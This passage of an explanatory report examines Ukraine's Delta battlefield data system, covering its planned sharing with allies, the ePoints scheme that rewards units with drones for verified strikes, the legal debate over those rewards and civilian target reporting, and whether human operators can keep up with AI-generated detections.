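"Every" is an exaggeration, since many Ukrainian drone models send no data to Delta. Driscoll was also arguing for changes to the US Army. The testimony presented Operation Jailbreak as the remedy, a project at Fort Carson, Colorado, to make the Army's existing equipment share data. Driscoll estimated that 30 to 50 companies were taking part by the tenth day. Military Times' *Trump says Ukraine lacks leverage. His own officials say otherwise* (2026) describes the project as a six-week sprint.

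Two months before the hearing, the Pentagon had chosen Maven, a system from the American company Palantir, to connect data across its forces. Driscoll, Delta's most prominent American admirer, left his post as Army secretary in early September, according to PBS News' *Driscoll offers no reason for his exit as Army secretary* (2026).

### Sharing the source code

Ukraine is now preparing a version for other countries, called Delta for Partners. Serhii Zahriichuk, chief technology officer at the Innovation Centre, described the plan to Allison at NATO Edge in November 2026 (Allison, 2026, *Countries on waiting list for Ukraine’s Delta battle system*). The Centre would share Delta's source code only with participating countries, which would receive new features as Ukraine developed them and could contribute their own.

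Zahriichuk said that the technical work was done. The Centre planned to open the code to Ukrainian companies by the end of 2026, spend some months testing it in Ukraine, including its security, and give it to the first country in 2027. Zahriichuk would not name the countries on the waiting list, and expected the first foreign users to test Delta rather than depend on it in operations.

Soon afterwards Germany became the first country to sign up publicly. Pistorius and Ukraine's defence minister, Evgeniy Khmara, signed a letter of intent in Berlin to develop, introduce and use Delta together, and Khmara's ministry announced it on 24 November. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Germany will become the first country to receive access to Ukraine’s DELTA* (2026) says that partners will be able to adapt the system to their own forces' needs. Germany plans to support Delta's development, partly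 through the IT Coalition, a group of countries that funds technology for Ukraine's forces. The two countries must still sign a separate agreement on the practical, technical and legal terms. Khmara signed the Norwegian letter in Oslo on 24 November.

Neither letter gives the partner any Ukrainian operational data, so a German unit using its copy of Delta will not see the Russian positions that Ukrainian soldiers have marked. It will have to fill the map from its own drones, radars and reports. Much of Delta's value in Ukraine comes from the number of people who add data to it every day.

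By contrast, the AI partnership that Britain signed with Ukraine on 24 August 2026 gives access to Avengers Labs data for training AI models, but does not commit British forces to using Delta. Rozouvan reports that one of the first two projects will use AI to turn fibre-optic cables into sensors, and the other will develop low-power AI chips for unmanned systems. Neither closely resembles a battlefield map. Three British companies, Sintela, Mind Foundry and Skyral, are involved. A defence source told Rozouvan that Britain was also considering using the data for "decision support and target identification functions", which would be closer to what Avengers does.

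### Should the US Army license Delta?

Andreasen wants the US Army to go further than any of these agreements and license Delta now, because an American target report has to pass through several separate systems. A drone crew may see a vehicle on its control station, report the position by voice or chat and send a screenshot to a staff section. Someone there enters the target into the command post's map software, and someone else types it into the artillery's fire control system. If part of this happens on a classified network, the drone crew or an allied officer may not be able to see the result. With Delta, they could all work from the same record.

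Andreasen also argues that no American programme can match Delta's four years of use in a large war, under jamming, cyberattack and constant losses. Yurii Myronenko, the Ukrainian ministry's inspector general, told Military Times in May 2026 that Delta had 270,000 registered users. Andreasen believes that starting again with an American design would take years, during which units would train on disconnected systems.

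Andreasen also writes that the Army would need suitable hosting, a cybersecurity review, an agreement on data rights, technical support, connections to its existing systems, and rules for separating American from coalition information. Access to the source code would help with some of these, since American engineers could inspect the program and run it on American servers. It would not settle who may see which information, and it could add work, because a modified American version would have to keep up with Ukraine's frequent updates.

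The need to connect Delta to other systems is probably the hardest obstacle to overcome. Until engineers linked it to the Army's existing fire control and intelligence systems, soldiers would have one more screen to copy from. Ho and Montgomery raise the same difficulty about Maven, since each service's systems have their own data standards and security rules. They add that about 1.3 million active-duty personnel need training. They recommend using Delta as a model for how the Pentagon introduces Maven. This would avoid the need for a licence, but the Pentagon would not get the ready-made software that Andreasen values.

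Andreasen proposes four measurements for whichever software the Army chooses: how long units take to get from a detection to a correct decision to attack, how often soldiers copy data by hand, how good the history of each target is, and whether the system keeps working when connections degrade. An exercise that took these measurements while American crews used Delta and then their current systems would be much better evidence for or against a licence than the count of vehicles lost at Hohenfels.

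## What is the case for and against targeting by data?

Ukraine also uses Delta to decide which units get more weapons. Under its Army of Drones Bonus programme, or ePoints, units earn points for results they can prove on video and spend them on drones and other equipment. Supporters say this sends scarce equipment to the crews who use it best. Critics worry that crews will hunt for points, and that people will check targets less carefully as software finds them faster.

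### From a video to a new drone

After a strike, the unit uploads its footage to Delta. Each claim needs at least two supporting videos, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game*, a Washington Post report from May 2026. One might come from the attack drone and the other from a reconnaissance drone watching it. The BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* describes how analysts in a Kyiv office block then check the footage, decide whether the target counts as hit or destroyed, and award the points. The analysts work with Brave1, the government's defence technology programme. Only units receive points, not individual soldiers.

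The unit then logs in through Delta to Brave1 Market, an online shop for military equipment, and chooses what it wants. A state procurement agency signs the contract with the manufacturer and arranges delivery straight to the unit, as Bondarenko (2026) explains in *В пять раз больше мотивации*. In the first version of the scheme, begun as a trial in 2024, units exchanged their points for cash. The shop replaced the cash payments in August 2025, and the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine soon reported that one batch of drones had arrived five days after the order. It called this a record, so most orders presumably took longer.

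Officials change the point values often and now keep them secret, so any list is a snapshot. Ronald Alcala, a US Army colonel who teaches law at West Point, gave these values in the Lieber Institute's *Gamifying War* (2026), published in January:

| Result | Points |
|---|---|
| Soldier captured with a drone's help | 120 |
| Mobile rocket system destroyed | up to 70 |
| Tank destroyed / damaged | 40 / 20 |
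| Drone operator killed / wounded | 25 / 15 |
| Other soldier killed / wounded | 12 / 8 |

A basic attack drone cost 1.3 points, so destroying a tank earned enough for about 30 drones and killing a soldier earned enough for nine. Capturing a soldier earned ten times as many points as killing one, partly because Ukraine can exchange prisoners for Ukrainians held by Russia.

The point value of an ordinary soldier has risen fastest. Brave1 told the BBC in 2025 that this value had gone from 2 points to 6, and officials doubled it that autumn. If a tank stayed at 40 points throughout, it went from being worth 20 soldiers to a little over three. Brave1's head, Andrii Hrytseniuk, told the Post that Russia had pulled its equipment back from the front and was relying on small groups of infantry. In the latest change, in December 2026, the government made Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 and Geran-5 drones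 worth five times as much as an ordinary Shahed.

### What the totals count

In August 2025, Shmyhal said Ukrainian forces used Delta to destroy more than 2,000 targets a day, as Rozouvan reported. His fuller statement, quoted in UNN's *Defense Forces to receive DELTA combat digital ecosystem*, gives a yearly total that combines destroyed and damaged targets. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine later counted 105,798 hits in January 2026 and 200,218 in June, or about 3,400 and 6,700 a day. Hits reached 257,264 in October, and the year's total had passed 2 million by November, according to Averre (2026), in *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback*. Averre adds that a hit means only that the drone struck its target, which may have survived.

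Part of the growth probably reflects more strikes, especially on other drones. hi-tech.ua's *Aviation, air defense, and snipers will get E-points for enemy damage* reports about 32,000 Russian drones hit in all of 2025. Ukrainian forces recorded about 60,000 in July 2026 alone (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defenders have neutralized over 260,000 enemy UAVs*) and 408,000 for the year by late October (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine’s Defence Forces have neutralized over 400,000 russian drones* (2026)).

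The number of soldiers hit each month changed little. ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026) lists 29,572 killed or wounded in January and 27,072 in June. So the near-doubling of the overall total does not mean that Russia was losing soldiers to drones twice as fast.

Units may also be reporting more of what they do. Early in 2026 Mission Control replaced two paper forms for drone missions, and by October the number of strike missions logged there had grown ninefold, according to РБК-Україна's *Зростання в 9 разів* (2026). Crews can hardly have flown nine times as many missions, so much of the increase must come from crews starting to log them. Units newly joining the scheme explain less, because it already covered 90–95% of fighting units in 2025.

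In April the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine (2026) said that points now also covered army aviation, snipers and the mobile teams that shoot down Shaheds. It is unclear how many of these results are counted in the monthly total, which the ministry describes as drone strikes.

Everyone who handles these numbers gains from higher ones. Units get more drones, the ministry gets a success to announce, and the reviewers, though separate from the units, work for the government that runs the scheme. Averre argues that the footage makes the 2 million figure believable, and it does make outright invention difficult. It is less useful for confirming that two clips show different trucks, or that a soldier lying in a field was alive before the strike.

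The totals also shift without explanation. In April the ministry reported more than 35,300 soldiers killed or seriously wounded in March, but ArmyInform's October list gives 33,989. For August, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Record number of russian drones destroyed and increased maritime strikes* (2026) gives 30,246, and the later list gives 29,554. Reviewers may have rejected some claims, or the later list may leave out soldiers hit by other weapons. The General Staff publishes its own count of Russian drone losses, but UK Defence Journal (2026) warns that it comes from a different reporting system, so it is a poor check on Delta's count. An outside auditor could check Delta's count better by watching the footage for a random sample of approved claims, without knowing which unit sent them, and looking for duplicates.

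### The military case

Ukraine cannot give every unit as many drones as it wants. Under ePoints, units that have shown they can hit targets get more drones, and they choose the models that work on their part of the front. Volodymyr, a soldier in the 108th Territorial Defence Brigade, told the BBC that the scheme was "a way to make up for what we lose". A soldier in another brigade said it was one of the few things that still motivated worn-out men.

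The scheme also lets the government change priorities quickly. A new point value reaches every crew at once, and the results show up in Delta within weeks. "When we change the point values, we can see how motivation changes," said Mykhailo Fedorov, who created the scheme as digital minister and later became defence minister.

Infantry is the best test of that claim. Ukrainian drones killed or seriously wounded about 240,000 Russian soldiers in 2025, an average of 20,000 a month. In 2026, after officials had raised the reward, the monthly average rose to about 30,000. The ministry attributes the rise to the points. But Russia was also sending more small groups forward on foot, and Ukraine's supply of drones was changing. No group of units stayed on the old point values for comparison, so nobody can say how much of the rise the points caused.

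Even if the points work exactly as intended, they can only be as good as the strategy behind them. Delta's data can show whether crews are killing more infantry, but not whether that is the right goal. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in January 2026 that the "optimal level" of Russian losses was about 50,000 a month, more than Russia could replace. Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told the Post that killing infantry alone would not win the war. Franz-Stefan Gady, an analyst in Vienna, thought Russia was probably losing more men than it recruited but would not run out of them.

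Russia's use of similar tools gives Ukraine another reason to keep targeting by data. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* reports that in early 2025 Russian military scholars judged their own forces to be one and a half to two years behind, and named Delta as an example of what they lacked. Russian units now widely use two programs, Glaz and Groza. A drone operator marks a target in Glaz, which sends the coordinates to Groza on a tablet or laptop, and Groza calculates how to aim the gun. CSIS says this cuts the time from detection to impact from hours to minutes.

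Two other Russian systems are closer to Delta, but their status is less certain. Russia's defence minister, Andrei Belousov, announced a battlefield awareness system called Svod in August 2025, after an earlier attempt failed partly because of unreliable data links. Ukrainian military sources told CSIS about Astra-M, which resembles Delta, but CSIS does not know whether it will come into full use.

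Belousov has also ordered a database of drone strikes that links each operator's footage to a personal number, so instructors can follow a pilot's progress and engineers can train AI on the footage. CSIS thinks Russia is slower to invent such tools but quick to spread the ones that work. Russia's interest in them is a strong argument for Ukraine's shared map and strike records, but a weaker one for rewards, since an army can collect all this data without rewarding kills.

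### Chasing points

*Gamified War in Ukraine* (Al-Majdalani, 2026) applies Goodhart's law to the points scheme: when a measure becomes a goal, it stops being a good measure. Crews may prefer targets that earn many points over ones that matter more to the battle. They may also send several drones at something another unit is already attacking.

This is mostly a prediction, but a complaint from one soldier to the BBC fits it. The soldier, who gave his name as Dymytro, said that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits, and attacked vehicles that were already disabled to earn more points. His account alone can't show how common this is. Hitting a disabled tank again makes sense if the Russians could tow it away and repair it, and units earn 20 more points for a destroyed tank than for a damaged one. Another strike is a waste if the tank is already a wreck. Delta's history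 of attacks on each target should help reviewers tell the difference.

Al-Majdalani also worries about work that is hard to film, such as repair and resupply. The government has partly addressed this by awarding points for reconnaissance, mine-laying, logistics and evacuation. Evacuating a wounded comrade with a ground robot now earns more than hitting an infantry position. But a unit that has lost most of its drones has fewer chances to earn replacements, however well it fights. Units still receive ordinary military supplies outside the shop, which should reduce this problem.

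Fedorov replies that data can suggest changes "but the foundation is always military strategy". His answer covers how officials set the point values, but not what a crew does when its commander wants it to watch a quiet road and a 40-point tank is within range. The ministry could find out by comparing the targets that commanders assigned with those that crews attacked, before and after a change in values.

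### Are the rewards legal?

Two US Army lawyers, Chad Bird and Michelle Lukomski, argue in the Lieber Institute's *Ready Soldier One* (2025) that the points scheme encourages soldiers to obey the law of war, which requires them to distinguish military targets from civilians. A crew that wants points has to film what it attacked, and investigators can later use the footage.

Bird and Lukomski concede two weaknesses. They did not know whether units must submit all their footage, so a unit might not upload footage of a questionable attack. A crew might also strike on incomplete information to earn points. Bird and Lukomski think Ukraine's shortage of munitions will discourage hasty strikes, but the points system weakens that deterrent. If a kill earns enough points for nine basic drones, a crew can use several on doubtful targets and still end up with more drones than it started with.

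The first weakness is more serious because the archive of claims will contain few of the cases that investigators most need. A strike that kills a civilian earns no points, so the crew has no reason to send the video to Kyiv. Mission Control may help because it records missions whether or not anyone claims points for them, so investigators could look for flights with no matching video.

Alcala examines a different objection, that Ukraine's scheme amounts to "outlawry", which means declaring enemies to be outside the law's protection and inviting others to kill them. The term appears in the American Civil War's code of conduct and in some later military manuals, but not in the main treaties on the law of war. Alcala concludes that the scheme does not appear to break the law, because it rewards attacks that are already legal and does not tell soldiers to ignore a surrender. But he urges caution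 because rewards may influence how soldiers interpret an ambiguous situation.

The British military manual, which Alcala quotes, is hard to reconcile with this conclusion. It bans putting a price on an enemy's head, and extends the ban to "rewards for the killing or wounding of all enemies" or of a class of them, such as officers. Read literally, the ban covers the 12 points for any soldier and the 25 for a drone operator. The manual allows rewards for taking prisoners unharmed, so it would permit the 120 points for a capture.

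Alcala doesn't explain why the British rule wouldn't cover Ukraine's points, but there are possible reasons. The manual states Britain's view and doesn't bind Ukraine. The German and Canadian manuals don't mention outlawry. The rule may also be aimed at bounties that tempt private people to kill for money, whereas ePoints gives equipment to soldiers who already have the right to fight. Alcala is therefore probably right that no treaty clearly bans the scheme. But if Britain copied the scheme, it would apparently break a rule in its own manual.

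Awarding 8 points for wounding a soldier and 12 for killing one creates a small incentive to attack someone who is already too badly hurt to defend himself, which the law forbids. The ministry's more recent announcements put killed and seriously wounded soldiers in one group, so the gap may have closed, but outsiders can't check while the point values are secret.

Video does not always show whether an attack was lawful either. The Post describes footage of a Russian soldier who sees a drone close to him, throws his hands above his head and starts to run. The video cuts out, and a second one shows his body. The Post interprets his reaction as panic, and running is hardly a clear sign of surrender. But reviewers who verify hits may not check whether the man was trying to surrender.

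### Civilians who report targets

Some sightings in Delta come from civilians. They identify themselves through Diia, the government's app for public services, and use a chatbot called eVorog ("eEnemy") to report Russian troops and equipment. Officials check the reports and pass them to Delta. Al-Majdalani writes that these reports may be the first step towards an artillery or drone strike.

Civilians are protected from attack except while they take a direct part in the fighting. Whether sending a message to the eVorog chatbot counts as direct participation probably depends on how closely the message is tied to a particular attack. Someone who sends a tank's position so that artillery can fire minutes later is closer to direct participation than someone whose report of a convoy joins hundreds of others. Al-Majdalani points out that the chatbot does not show users that they could lose their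 protection.

Under the law, a person who loses protection by sending reports regains it after stopping. But Russian soldiers who know about eVorog may suspect anyone holding a phone, including people who have never used the service. Ukraine could reduce the risk by warning users plainly, though this would probably lead to fewer reports.

### Can people keep up with the software?

Tsvok, the ministry's AI chief, told Hunder that Ukraine follows the principle of keeping a human in the loop for combat decisions, but that AI systems could eventually outpace people. CSIS finds the same principle in Russian military doctrine, so outsiders can learn little from it about what happens in a command post.

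The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* accepts that people validate what Avengers finds, but asks whether exhausted operators can do so properly with up to 12,000 detections a week. That number alone doesn't prove overload, since it works out at about 70 an hour for the entire front, or less than one an hour each if a hundred operators shared them equally. The load is surely uneven, though, and the figure dates from 2024. The useful measure is how many alerts one operator gets during a heavy attack, and how many that operator rejects. The Cipher Brief sensibly suggests treating an approval rate near 100% as a warning sign. The ministry's announcements about Avengers do not include an approval rate.

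Ukraine has already given up individual approval in at least one case. Its Octopus interceptor can find and destroy an incoming drone without a person approving each interception, according to The Cipher Brief, which argues that waiting for approval during a mass attack could lead to deaths. Misidentifying a drone is also less likely to kill a civilian than misidentifying a car.

Most other warnings about hasty review are general. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (June 2026) argues that people tend to defer to a machine's output, and that an army cannot excuse poor checks by citing time pressure it created. It calls for a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions. Its detailed evidence comes from Gaza, and it mentions Ukraine only briefly.

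Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, also bases the analysis on systems Israel reportedly uses. The law requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify a target, and Wolf argues that this duty covers how an army designs and sets up its software as well as the operator's final check. For Avengers, the duty could include choosing the minimum confidence score for an alert.

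The comparison with Gaza has limits. One Israeli system reportedly rated people as likely militants from large datasets, and the operator's only check was whether the target was male. An Avengers operator can see from the picture whether the object is a tank. The picture helps much less with a pickup truck, which may carry soldiers or a family.

Illia, who serves in Ukraine's National Guard, said in AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* (2025) that he had seen AI guidance lock onto a target "regardless of whether it's a civilian vehicle or not". He was talking about guidance software, and his account doesn't connect it to Delta or Avengers. The same article reports that Russian troops sometimes use civilian cars and clothes, which makes it harder for both people and software to tell civilians from soldiers. It also quotes Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, who said in 2025 that Ukraine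 had no regulation limiting military AI, only a white paper without legal force.

None of these accounts documents a mistaken strike or a civilian death caused by Delta or Avengers, but this is weak evidence that the systems are safe. The military keeps the footage, independent investigators can rarely reach the front, and someone who finds a burnt-out civilian car cannot tell whether a soldier or a program detected it first.
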